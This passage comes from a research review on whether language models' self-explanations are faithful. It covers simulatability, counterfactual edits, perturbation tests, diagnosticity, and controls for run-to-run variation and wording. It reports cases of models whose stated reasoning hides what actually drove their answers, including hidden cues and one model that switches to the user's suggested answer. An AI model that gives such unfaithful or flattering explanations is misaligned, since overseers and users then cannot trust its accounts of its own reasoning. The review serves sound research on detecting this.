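A gain of zero doesn't prove that an explanation is unfaithful either. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark on which none of four explanation methods helped on average, calls simulatability a necessary condition for faithful and complete explanations. But even a faithful and complete explanation may give no gain if the observer can't use it or already knows what it contains.

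### People and language-model judges

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ask only whether explanations are useful, leaving aside whether they are faithful. They changed StrategyQA questions in seven ways. Three used language models prompted to write related questions. The other four were more controlled: replacing a key term with a similar or broader one, swapping quantifiers such as "all" and "some", adding a relevant fact, and reversing an assumption.

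Two language models acted as judges, predicting how GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 would answer. Explanations raised the weaker judge's accuracy by about 31 points on average and the stronger judge's by about 15. The weaker judge usually gained most when a key term was replaced, while changes of quantifier were among those that produced the largest gains for the stronger one. When facts were added, explanations helped the stronger judge little because it was already right 62.7 percent of the time without them. A researcher could therefore make the same explanations look more or less useful by choosing different questions.

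Twenty-eight people did the same task for GPT-4's explanations, and their accuracy rose only from 61.4 to 63.4 percent. The change ranged from −2 points on questions written by GPT-3.5 to +6 on those with added facts, but with 100 questions of each kind, 6 points is only six answers. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of that may come from seeing each question a second time, but it is still worrying that confidence rose so much more than accuracy. One participant reasoned that since the explanation compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, the model would judge police officers' work to be dangerous. Hong and Roth give this as an example of a persuasive detail that doesn't determine the model's answer.

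The language-model judge agreed with people's yes/no predictions only about 60 percent of the time, so its larger gains are weak evidence about human readers. The judges also had to decide whether the new answer could be inferred at all, and explanations may have made them more willing to guess.

### Training for predictability

In 2020, Hase and colleagues tried to train models to write explanations that help an observer, while penalising leakage. With their more stable method, only one of four changes in the adjusted score was statistically significant. Hase and Potts had more success with chain-of-thought reasoning in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026).

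In their method, the model answers two related questions, and an observer reads its reasoning on the first and predicts its answer to the second. If the prediction is wrong, the model rewrites its reasoning until the observer predicts correctly, with up to ten attempts. Training then makes the successful reasoning more likely and the failed reasoning less likely. In one setting, the first question contains a cue, such as the user's opinion, and the second is the same question without it. In the other, a language model writes a new question on the same topic. For this second setting, Hase and Potts kept only questions on which the tested model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so that the observer couldn't succeed by giving its own answer.

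Before training, the observer detected 12 percent of the cases in which a cue changed gpt-oss-120b's answer on natural language inference. After training, the observer detected 87 percent, with false alarms below 3 percent. When asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut, the trained model first reasoned towards "yes", then wrote "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective" and answered "no", as the user had suggested.

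On the generic questions, accuracy rose by only about 2 points. On two of the four datasets, the observer improved even without reading the reasoning, so the gain there came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. Hase and Potts saw no transfer between the two settings. Training on cues that favoured an answer also barely helped with cues against one, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. The model seems to have learned to disclose a particular kind of influence, which is useful for monitoring but much narrower than learning to explain itself.

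Karvonen and colleagues trained models on a wider range of behaviour, asking them whether a given edit to the prompt would change their response. The training carried over to planted hints, which it had not included. But a model might answer such a question by internally working out its response to the edited prompt, a possibility that *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) raises for a similar test. It would then predict its response correctly without knowing the reasons for its first one. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to write open-ended explanations instead, the results were weaker and mixed.

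### Explanations that propose an edit

A model can also explain its prediction by stating what change to the input would reverse it. The experimenter can test such an explanation without an observer by making the edit and running the model again. Madsen and colleagues used this test alongside their redaction test. They found that for classifying sentiment, proposed edits were the most faithful of three kinds of explanation for Llama 2, but not for Mistral or Falcon.

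*Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar, 2025) extended the test to arithmetic. Llama 3.1 70B correctly calculated that a box of sweets weighed 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, it changed the first weight from 2 pounds to 3, which makes the correct answer 22. Given the revised problem in a new session, it answered 26. On this dataset, most models' answers to their revised problems matched the target less than 10 percent of the time. The rate rose considerably when the models could still see the earlier conversation, so the second prediction has to come from a new session.

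Reversing the prediction is not enough, because a large enough edit will reverse almost anything. Suppose a model predicts heart disease for a patient with a blood pressure of 135 and would change its prediction at 128. "If it were 110, I would have predicted no disease" is true but hardly informative, while "if it were 132" is closer and false. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, measured the overshoot:

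excess distance = distance to the proposed input − distance to the nearest input that reverses the prediction

The researchers used small datasets with two to four features and ran each model on every combination of values, so they could find the smallest edit that would change each prediction. When they asked for any edit that would reverse an income prediction, 97 percent of the edits worked. When they asked for the smallest such edit, only 36 percent did. OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset 46 percent of the time when asked for changes that would make it predict a price above $1.5 million. Across all models and datasets, models asked for the smallest edit that worked found it in 14.9 percent of cases. Neither more capable models nor those that reasoned at length were clearly better.

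Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, did find a strong effect of model size. They tested ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters, on film reviews and e-SNLI. Each doubling in size went with a 12-point increase in the share of a model's edits that reversed its prediction. Larger models also made a higher share of their edits within the passages that people had marked as evidence. Prompting the models to identify the key evidence before editing it made the explanations more plausible, with smaller edits that were closer to the human marks, but less faithful, as the edits tended to reverse fewer predictions.

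The two studies probably disagree about model size because they set different tasks. Changing "superb" to "dreadful" would reverse the prediction of almost any competent classifier, so a model can pass the film-review test using general knowledge of what a negative review looks like. Larger models have more of this knowledge and also classify the edited review more reliably. An experimenter could separate general knowledge from self-knowledge by having a different model write the edits and comparing the success rates. General knowledge is much less useful in Mayne and colleagues' boundary test, because a model can't use it to work out whether its own prediction would change at 132 or at 128.

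## What besides faithfulness can produce a high or low association?

Perturbation tests detect influence by changing one thing and observing whether another changes with it. Faithfulness is about whether the explanation is true, so a model can give unfaithful explanations and do well on these tests, or give faithful ones and do badly.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes a predict-then-explain model with two equations. With *x* for the input, *y* for the prediction and *e* for the explanation, they are

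- *y* = f(*x*, *u*)
- *e* = g(*x*, *y*, *v*)

Here *u* and *v* stand for everything else that affects each output, such as habits from training or randomness in word choice. The explanation depends on the prediction, and both depend on the input. This is enough to make them change together, even if *g* does not describe *f*.

A hypothetical sentiment classifier reads "I saw The Godfather at a festival, and it was superb and moving," labels the review positive, and explains, "The reviewer found the film superb." The table describes six versions of this classifier, with arrows showing what influences what. The "steered" version writes its explanation before the label, and the others write it afterwards.

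| Version | What influences what | Faithful? | Would pass | Would fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | the reviewer's verdict → label; the verdict → explanation | Yes | All the tests | None |
| Shortcut | "festival" → label → explanation ← "superb" | No | Noise, crossed masking | Removing "superb"; inserting "festival" |
| Keyword | "superb" → label, whatever the words around it mean; "superb" → explanation | No | Noise, crossed masking, removing or inserting "superb" | A related review that says "anything but superb" |
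| Steered | "festival" → explanation → label | No | Noise, crossed masking, edited reasoning | Removing "superb"; inserting "festival" |
| Two cues | "superb" → label ← "moving"; "superb" → explanation | Yes | Noise, sufficiency, inserting "superb" | Removing "superb" |
| Stored knowledge | "superb" → label ← the film's reputation; "superb" → explanation | Yes | Noise, sufficiency, inserting "superb" | Removing "superb" |

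### High association without faithfulness

The shortcut version labels reviews by the word "festival", perhaps because festival reviews in its training data were mostly favourable. It then selects praise that fits the label. It passes both the noise test and the crossed test of Wiegreffe and colleagues because damage to the label also damages the explanation. Inserting "festival" into a hostile review would reveal the shortcut, but inserting random adjectives and adverbs would miss it because "festival" is a noun.

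The keyword version is harder to detect. It labels a review positive whenever "superb" appears, while its explanation reports what the reviewer thought. Both outputs depend on the same word, so their profiles of input words match, and deleting or inserting the word changes both. *NeuroFaith* (2025) raises this objection to comparing attributions in general, because they may show that the same parts of a model were active for both outputs but don't show what those parts represent. The difference appears only on inputs where the two uses of the word lead to different results, such as "anything but superb".

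A better metric would not help here. Siegel and colleagues prove that a model can't do well on CCT, phi-CCT or F-AUROC if its mentions of inserted words are statistically independent of the words' effects. That doesn't rule out a high score for the keyword version, which mentions "superb" exactly when the word matters but gives the wrong reason why it matters.

In the steered version, the written reasoning determines the label. If the word "festival" appears, the model lists the film's merits, and otherwise it lists the faults. Replacing the merits with faults would reverse the label, so the reasoning passes the editing tests and is causally faithful. But a reader would not learn from it that the word "festival" determined which list the model wrote.

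To detect this, an experimenter has to measure the hidden factor's effect on the label directly, as the studies with planted hints do. It isn't enough to show that "festival" changes the reasoning and, separately, that changes to the reasoning alter the label. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates why with a boulder that rolls towards a hiker. The hiker ducks because of the boulder and survives because of ducking, but the boulder does not cause the hiker to survive. Likewise, deleting "festival" might lead a model to praise the acting instead of the music but still give the same label.

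### When two cues are each enough

Suppose the two-cue version gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 if the review contains "superb", "moving" or both, and 0.10 if it contains neither.

| "superb" | "moving" | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 0.95 |
| Deleted | Present | 0.95 |
| Present | Deleted | 0.95 |
| Deleted | Deleted | 0.10 |

The explanation cites "superb", which was enough for the label. Its comprehensiveness is 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, the same score an irrelevant word would get. Its sufficiency is also 0.95 − 0.95 = 0, which is a perfect score. Deleting both words lowers the probability by 0.85, but an experimenter who deletes only the cited word would miss this drop.

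Shapley values handle this case better. "Superb" adds 0.85 if revealed first and nothing if revealed second, so its value is (0.85 + 0) / 2 = 0.425, and "moving" gets the same. CC-SHAP still penalizes a faithful explanation that cites only one of the two words. If the explanation depends only on "superb", its profile is (1, 0), the label's is (0.5, 0.5), and the score is 0.71.

Mueller argues that any method that identifies a cause by removing it and looking for a change will systematically miss causes when several are each sufficient. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) illustrates this with a tiny network in which two internal units, A and B, each copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off either unit alone leaves the output unchanged. The paper concludes that the right report on this evidence is that either pathway suffices, and that preferring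 simpler explanations cannot help choose between them.

More informative interventions can show that A also affects the output. If the input is 0 and the experimenter sets only A to 1, the output becomes 1, which an account based on B alone cannot explain. Similarly, adding "superb" to a film review that contains neither cue raises the probability of "positive" from 0.10 to 0.95. This test works because the example has only two cues. In larger networks, the backup pathways may depend on context, and the paper describes finding a suitable set of interventions as an open problem.

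The conflict between the two erasure scores also raises the question of what the explanation means. It could mean that "superb" was enough for the label, which is true, or that the label would have been different without it, which is false. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. The paper attributes this to gaps in the general requirement that an explanation accurately represent the model's behaviour. The requirement doesn't specify how to interpret an explanation, which comparisons are relevant to that interpretation, or how to combine the results, so each test has its own rules for these.

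Shanklin and colleagues think that the purpose of an explanation can justify choosing one test over another. Their case study is the notice US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which lists the principal reasons. Suppose an applicant has a low income and missed payments, and the model would have refused them for either alone. A notice that cites only income gives a sufficient reason, but the applicant might find a better-paid job and be refused again. If the notice is meant to help people qualify next time, comprehensiveness is the more suitable test, and failing it is a real defect. The same explanation would be fine for a developer who wants to know whether income can trigger a refusal.

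### When the model fills in missing evidence

The stored-knowledge version uses the reviewer's verdict but falls back on the film's reputation when there is none. Deleting "superb" leaves the title, and the model still answers "positive". *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) reports that language models may still predict a sentiment after every word expressing one is removed, and that they answer questions whose inputs lack the necessary information.

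Herrewijnen and colleagues say that such a result can be evidence of an unfaithful explanation, because the cited words were not the true basis of the prediction. That follows if the model relied on the film's reputation all along, but not if it used the reputation only because the experimenter had deleted the verdict. Replacing "superb" with "dreadful" helps to separate the two cases. A model that ignores the review will still answer "positive", while one that gives more weight to the reviewer's verdict will change its answer. Using an invented title can also help, because the model can't have learned anything about the film.

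### Faithfulness or self-consistency?

These cases support Parcalabescu and Frank's view that existing tests measure self-consistency, not faithfulness. The tests check whether a model's outputs on specially designed inputs are consistent with each other. A faithful model's outputs should be consistent, but so might those of a model that computes its answers and explanations along entirely separate pathways.

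"On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations" argues that a good result can only be provisional, because researchers may not yet have found the edit that exposes an inconsistency. The paper compares the experimenter to a police officer who questions a suspect for hours. A real test of faithfulness would be more like a lie detector, which uses internal signs that the suspect can't easily suppress. The paper applies the same standard to its own measure, CC-SHAP, which it describes as a step closer to the model's workings but still a measure of self-consistency.

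Their evidence is that the tests disagree. They ran eight existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same 11 models. On e-SNLI, the tests counted between 1 percent (misleading hints) and 65 percent (inserted words) of Llama 2 7B's outputs as faithful. This shows that no single test can measure faithfulness as a whole. It is weaker evidence that none of them measures any part of it, because the hints test reasoning written before the answer, the inserted words test explanations written after it, and a model could be much more faithful in one than in the other.

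The main reply is that the test does more than check whether the model contradicts itself, because changing the input and observing the model's behaviour provides causal evidence. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* gives the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. Suppose a model says that Jordan wanted to be helpful, but switches to "to take credit" when the experimenter inserts "secretly". The inserted word is the only controlled difference between the two inputs, so we can attribute the change to that word without knowing what else influenced either answer. An explanation that still cites Jordan's generosity leaves out something that affected the answer.

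The two sides also seem to expect different things from an explanation. "The reviewer found the film superb" is a claim about which feature of the input led to the label. It can be true even if separate parts of the network produced the label and the explanation, just as a colleague can correctly explain someone else's decision. Parcalabescu and Frank want an explanation to correspond to the model's weights, which few explanations in ordinary words are meant to do. Interventions on the input are suited to testing the more modest claim about input features, although the keyword version shows that they need to include the right inputs.

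The point about provisional results is weaker if faithfulness comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg propose. A reasonable sample is enough to support a claim that, for a stated kind of input and edit, explanations omit an influential word in 20 percent of cases. That claim would still hold if someone found a new edit that fools the model, though it would not cover that edit.

Tests that look inside the model need controls too. Eftekharizadeh looked for internal signs that models use the planted expert's opinion when they explain their answers. In the strongest case, a direction in a model's activations recovered which option the expert had endorsed almost perfectly (an R² of 0.95), and altering the activations along it changed what the model was likely to write next. The effect was larger than that of a random direction with matching geometry. But a direction fitted the same way to scrambled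 labels reproduced 61 to 76 percent of the effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had endorsed. Eftekharizadeh concludes only that the use of the cue is "not established", since the model might use it through some other pathway.

### Random variation between runs

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that perturbation tests are unsuited to language models for three reasons, which they connect to the assumptions identified by Jacovi and Goldberg. The same model can give different outputs for the same input, which complicates the model assumption. Trivial changes, such as removing a comma, can alter a prediction, which undermines the prediction assumption. Models also rely on stored knowledge, which breaks the link between a word's importance and the effect of deleting it. Tests based on the linearity assumption depend on that link. These objections are sound as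 warnings, but the problems can be measured, and each needs a different control.

Random changes in predictions can lower the score of a perfectly faithful model. Suppose an experimenter makes 1,000 insertions. In 50 cases the inserted word changes the prediction, and in another 50 the prediction changes by chance. The model's explanations mention the word only in the 50 cases where it changed the prediction. The model scores 50 percent on the original counterfactual test, because its explanations mention the word in only half of the cases where the prediction changed. Its phi-CCT is 0.69, although a perfectly faithful model should score 1.

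Setting the temperature to 0, so that a model always picks its most probable next token, does not remove this variation in practice. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of coding agents, two runs of the same model at temperature 0 differed in whether they solved the task in 113 of 980 cases (11.5 percent), and the figure for another model was 12.7 percent. Small differences can accumulate over the many steps of a coding task, so a one-word classification should vary less, but an experimenter has to check that it does.

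The remedy is to run each input several times and compare the distributions of answers, as Matton and colleagues did. Repetition also shows how far two overall scores must differ before the difference means anything. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests how models count objects in images, uses the rule

smallest meaningful difference = 1.96 · σ · √2

where σ is the standard deviation of a score across repeated runs, and √2 allows for variation in both scores. Three runs of every model in every condition gave a pooled σ of 0.70 percentage points, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.9 points. Models varied greatly, however. The standard deviation was 0.19 points for GPT-6 Astra in its steadiest condition and 2.47 for Kimi K3 in its least steady one, which would require a difference of almost 7 points.

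Scores on tests of explanations are especially likely to vary between runs because the explanation varies as well as the answer. Parcalabescu and Frank repeated the existing tests alongside CC-SHAP. Because each run produced different explanations, scores on the existing tests had large standard deviations, though CC-SHAP's did not. Many published rankings of models are based on a single run.

### Sensitivity to wording

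Repeated runs can't show whether a model responded to the meaning of an edit or just to a change in the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence in each question and left the gender alone, it changed 14.1 percent of its answers, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The answer changes after the gender swap are therefore not enough to show that the model is biased.

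They argue that every edit changes both meaning and wording, and that the experimenter should subtract the effect of wording alone. Their baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of tokens as the edit under test, because heavier paraphrasing has larger effects. On one task, paraphrasing changed 6 percent of answers when it altered 5 percent of tokens, and 14 percent when it altered 60 percent.

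They used this baseline to re-examine a study that had found Llama models sensitive to gender and writing style in medical advice. Only 5 of 120 comparisons remained significant, and all 5 involved exaggerated language and the smaller of two models. They also show that comparing effects with the random variation between repeated runs is not enough. Of 24 combinations of edit, task and model, 14 had effects larger than this variation, but 12 of those 14 had effects no larger than those of paraphrasing.

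Real effects can still be detected against the baseline. When the question was "Is this patient male?", swapping the gender changed 87 percent of the smaller model's answers. In another experiment, Qwen3 32B had to decide whether a biography described a professor or a nurse. Making the subject female reduced the model's preference for "professor" by about 0.5 in log-odds, which hardly ever changed the answer but was clearly detectable in the probabilities. However, a paraphrase can accidentally change the meaning and inflate the baseline, so Yang and colleagues advise against treating a null result as proof that an edit has no effect.

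This makes it harder for tests of explanations to attribute a changed answer to the inserted word. Siegel and colleagues call Qwen 2.5 72B's explanation about the man sweeping the ground unfaithful because it doesn't mention "greyish". That word did change the prediction, but perhaps any extra adjective would have done so. In that case, an explanation that cited the building's colour would be misleading too. The accurate explanation would be that the prediction was unstable, but models hardly ever give that explanation. Trying several other adjectives in the same place would show whether the change depended on "greyish" in particular.

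The problem is most serious for edits with weak effects, such as random adjectives. It matters much less for Eftekharizadeh's planted expert, because its effect was far larger than that of any plausible paraphrase.

After subtracting both baselines, an experimenter can use confidence intervals to check whether the remaining effect could be due to the choice of examples. If 50 of 100 explanations pass a test, the 95 percent interval runs from about 40 to 60 percent, so a model that passes 55 percent is not demonstrably better. For more complicated scores, Yang and colleagues use a bootstrap, drawing 1,000 random samples from their data with replacement and recalculating the score for each. They keep each question's edit and paraphrase together, so that unusually difficult questions affect both equally.

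A comparison with a narrow interval can still be badly designed. None of these controls accounts for stored knowledge, because a model that recognises The Godfather will recognise it in every run, under every paraphrase and in any sample of reviews that name the film.

### Asking for an explanation can change the prediction

All these tests require the model to explain itself, and asking for an explanation can change what it predicts. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite evidence that asking can affect accuracy. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on individual answers. They had three models answer a survey about affordable housing as Americans with a given party and housing situation. The models rated their support for a project an eighth of a mile or two miles from home and said how they would vote on it. Each model answered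 90 matched sets of prompts in three formats: the choice alone, the choice then a brief explanation, and the explanation then the choice. Each set had four answers, which gave 360 comparisons per model for each format with an explanation. The table shows how often the choice differed from the one given without an explanation.

| Model | Choice first (%) | Explanation first (%) | Difference in points |
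|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.6 | 20.6 | 17.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 20.6 | 29.7 | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.4 | 35.3 | 33.9 |

Every answer came from a separate run with some randomness, so a few choices would have differed anyway. The choice-first column gives a rough idea of how many, because an explanation can't influence a choice that precedes it. This baseline is imperfect, since those prompts also announced that an explanation would follow. It still suggests that much of Phi-4's explanation-first figure of 29.7 percent is not due to the explanations, since 20.6 percent of its choices differed when the explanation came second.

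Averages can hide these changes. Writing the explanation first lowered Gemma's ratings by 0.356 points on average, on scales from 1 to 4, but Phi-4's by only 0.011. Phi-4's ratings became less supportive in 15.3 percent of cases and more supportive in 14.4 percent, and the shifts almost cancelled out.

An explanation written before the choice therefore accompanies a different prediction from the one the model makes when it isn't asked for reasons. For this reason, Cai and colleagues do not use the explanations to account for the direct choices. A developer who wants to understand a classifier that normally outputs only labels should get the label first and the explanation afterwards, and check that the labels match those from ordinary use. If the label changes when the model has to explain it, even a faithful explanation will describe a decision that the deployed system does not make.

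## Do the tests separate faithful from unfaithful explanations when the truth is known?

Researchers who test explanations usually can't check the result, because nobody knows how the model reached its predictions. If a test counts 60 percent of a model's explanations as faithful, the true figure could be 20 percent or 90. To find out whether the test works, researchers must try it on explanations whose faithfulness they already know. They can do this by building the reason for a prediction into the model, for example by editing a fact it relies on or training it to follow a hidden rule. They then run the test on an explanation that gives this reason and on one that gives a different reason, and compare the results.

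### Diagnosticity

Diagnosticity is how often a test scores a faithful explanation above an unfaithful one. If F is the test's score, *u* a faithful explanation and *v* an unfaithful explanation of the same prediction, then

D(F) = P(F(*u*) > F(*v*)) ≈ number of pairs with F(*u*) > F(*v*) / number of pairs

A perfect test has a diagnosticity of 1, and a test that assigns random scores has a diagnosticity of 0.50. A result well below 0.50 means the unfaithful explanation usually gets the higher score.

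Researchers first used this measure for attribution methods, with random word scores as the unfaithful explanations. Random text would not work for free-text explanations, because it would not explain anything. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, instead edited two copies of a model so that they should give the same answer for different reasons. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", one copy receives the fact that she is a researcher and the other that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher, not a singer" is then faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second. Zaman and Srivastava call the resulting measure causal diagnosticity. They used four tasks:

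| Task | Example question | Reason in one copy | Reason in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | Is Rihanna a singer? | She is a researcher | She is a lawyer |
| Analogy | Athens is to Greece as Paris is to which country? | Both are capitals | Both are cities, but Paris is no longer a capital |
| Object counting | How many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits? | Grape and kiwifruit are | Countertop and kiwifruit are |
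| Multi-hop reasoning | Are more people today related to Genghis Khan than to Julius Caesar, who had three children? | Genghis Khan had seven children | He had eleven |

In the main experiments, they edited a model by adding the new facts to its prompt and telling it to use them. They also supplied pre-written explanations so that each one mentioned the edited fact. The table gives the diagnosticity of seven tests for Qwen-2.5-7B and then Gemma-2-9B. CC-SHAP has two rows because it applies to explanations written before or after the answer.

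| Test | Fact-checking | Analogy | Object counting | Multi-hop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-SHAP, after the answer | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
| Counterfactual test | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| Reasoning cut short | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
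| Filler tokens (dots) | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Mistakes added | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP, before the answer | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No test was significantly better than chance for both models on every task. Paraphrasing came closest, scoring above 0.50 in all eight measurements and significantly so in five, but even at its best (0.609) it failed on about four pairs in ten. No test was significantly better than chance on multi-hop reasoning, though with only 200 questions, a score had to reach about 0.57 to be significant.

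The same test could also give opposite results for the two models. On fact-checking, the test that replaces the reasoning with dots scored 0.824 for Qwen but 0.280 for Gemma, which means that it usually gave Gemma's unfaithful explanation the higher score. Zaman and Srivastava suspect that damaged reasoning is out of distribution for the models, so the tests partly measure how each model reacts to strange text.

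The experiment may also mislabel reasoning that comes before the answer. Suppose the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, and the experimenter then inserts reasoning that she is a lawyer. The model might answer no because of the inserted reasoning. This reasoning counts as unfaithful in the experiment, although the answer depends on it. Lanham and colleagues' tests edit the reasoning to detect this kind of dependence, so some of their apparent errors may be correct results about causal faithfulness.

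### Why yes-or-no tests score near zero

The scores near zero mostly come from how the formula treats ties. A yes-or-no test often gives both explanations in a pair the same result, and the formula counts each such pair as a failure. A test that flipped a coin for each explanation would pass the faithful one and fail the unfaithful one a quarter of the time, so its diagnosticity would be 0.25. A test that passed everything would score 0, although it never rated an unfaithful explanation above a faithful one.

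In this experiment, the counterfactual test would almost always produce a tie. Both explanations go with the same model and input, so an inserted word changes the prediction for both or for neither. The inserted word is random, and the experimenters wrote the explanations without it, so neither explanation is likely to mention it. Simulatability has a similar problem because both explanations support the same answer by design. An observer will predict "no" whether the explanation says that Rihanna is a researcher or a lawyer. A different question, such as whether Rihanna is a researcher, would separate the two explanations. The near-zero scores therefore show that these tests could not distinguish the explanations within each pair, which is much weaker than showing that they score unfaithful explanations higher.

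Zaman and Srivastava also compared yes-or-no and continuous versions of the four tests that edit reasoning. The original versions record only whether the answer changes. The continuous versions use the change in the predicted answer's probability, from *p* before the edit to *p*′ after it:

- for cut reasoning, dots and mistakes, score = |*p* − *p*′|
- for paraphrasing, score = 1 − |*p* − *p*′|

For Qwen, the continuous version scored higher in all 16 comparisons. On fact-checking, diagnosticity rose from 0.030 to 0.752 for cutting the reasoning short and from 0.074 to 0.493 for adding mistakes. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that continuous tests are more diagnostic. A continuous score can pick up small differences, but much of this gain comes from breaking ties. Random numbers would almost never tie, so they would score 0.50 on the same pairs. Adding mistakes was therefore no better than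 chance, even after gaining 0.419.

Giving ties half credit would make the comparison fairer:

adjusted diagnosticity = P(F(*u*) > F(*v*)) + ½ · P(F(*u*) = F(*v*))

A coin flip and a test that passes every explanation would then both score 0.50. The published scores can't be converted because they don't distinguish ties from pairs in which the unfaithful explanation scored higher.

### Whether the edits took hold

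The method depends on the edited fact becoming the model's reason for its answer. Zaman and Srivastava had doubts about whether this happened and checked using perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. If an edit has worked, the faithful explanation should have lower perplexity than the unfaithful one. This was true of nearly all pairs on fact-checking but of fewer than half on the analogy task, probably because the edits contradicted widely known facts.

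If a model still treats Paris as the capital of France, both analogy explanations may be faithful, so CC-SHAP's 0.939 for Gemma is hard to count as a success. The faithful explanation in this task also has to be the one about cities, because the capital relation holds in only one copy. A test that responded only to the difference in wording could therefore score far above or far below 0.50, which may explain both the 0.939 for Gemma and the 0.318 for Qwen.

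The good result on fact-checking is not conclusive either. The edited fact was in the prompt, so an explanation that repeats it should have low perplexity even if the model did not use the fact to answer.

The highest fact-checking score proved fragile in further experiments. Zaman and Srivastava tried explanations generated by the model itself, a method called MEMIT that edits facts in the model's weights, and a chat version of the same model. The table gives the filler-token test's diagnosticity on fact-checking in each case.

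| Set-up | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fact in the prompt, pre-written explanations | 0.824 |
| The same, with explanations written by the model | 0.475 |
| The same, with the fact edited into the weights | 0.459 |
| Chat version of Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.299 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.280 |

Zaman and Srivastava report that the two editing methods gave strongly correlated results (0.91 on fact-checking) and conclude that the choice between them makes little difference. But the correlation comes from simulatability and the counterfactual test, which score near zero with either method. The correlation among the other six scores on this task is about −0.37.

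Scores did not rise consistently with model size, and weak edits can't easily explain this, because the edits seemed to work better in larger models. With the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen, paraphrasing scored 0.936 on object counting but only 0.396 on analogies.

### When tests disagree

An older approach is to run several tests on the same models and see whether they agree. Parcalabescu and Frank's Comparative Consistency Bank does this for 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples each. For Llama 2 7B on e-SNLI, results ranged from 1 to 65 percent across tests of two different kinds of explanation.

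Their ComVE results allow a fairer comparison, because both the counterfactual test and input reconstruction apply to explanations written after the answer. For Falcon 7B, 22 percent of explanations were faithful by the counterfactual test and 95 percent by input reconstruction. For the chat version, the figures were 23 and 0 percent. The two tests therefore rank the models in opposite orders.

Other disagreements between tests follow from the scoring rules. Parcalabescu and Frank altered Falcon 7B's reasoning on e-SNLI in four ways, and the model hardly ever changed its answer. An unchanged answer counts as a failure when the reasoning is cut short, replaced with dots or given added mistakes, but as a pass when it is paraphrased. Falcon 7B's reasoning therefore passed the first three tests 1, 0 and 5 percent of the time, and the paraphrasing test 99 percent of the time. GPT-2 scored 0 percent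 on the first three and 100 percent on paraphrasing.

Tests can also give conflicting results for the same explanation. In an experiment by Dhaini and colleagues, two faithfulness metrics gave different verdicts on 36 to 54 percent of ECQA cases, depending on the model. The expected rate would be 50 percent if each verdict were decided by a separate fair coin flip.

Two tests that give opposite verdicts on an explanation may both be right if they measure different properties. If they measure the same property, one must be wrong, but the disagreement can't show which. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* applied two further tests to reasoning that had failed to mention an influential hint. One replaced the reasoning with dots. The other trained the model to unlearn each reasoning step and passed the reasoning if unlearning any single step changed the answer, which is a lenient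 standard. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the reasoning texts to which the unlearning test could be applied passed it. This result is compatible with judging the same texts unfaithful for omitting the hint, because a text can leave out the hint and still contain a step that matters to the answer.

Agreement between tests is also hard to interpret, since the same confound can affect several of them. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) proposes FaithMATE, which trains a model to do well on one test and then measures its scores on the others. Sun treats existing tests as proxies for faithfulness and argues for using several together. If training on one test raises scores on the others, the tests have something in common, but it could be sensitivity to longer or more repetitive reasoning. Checking whether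 it is faithfulness still requires cases where the truth is known.

### Using the label as its own explanation

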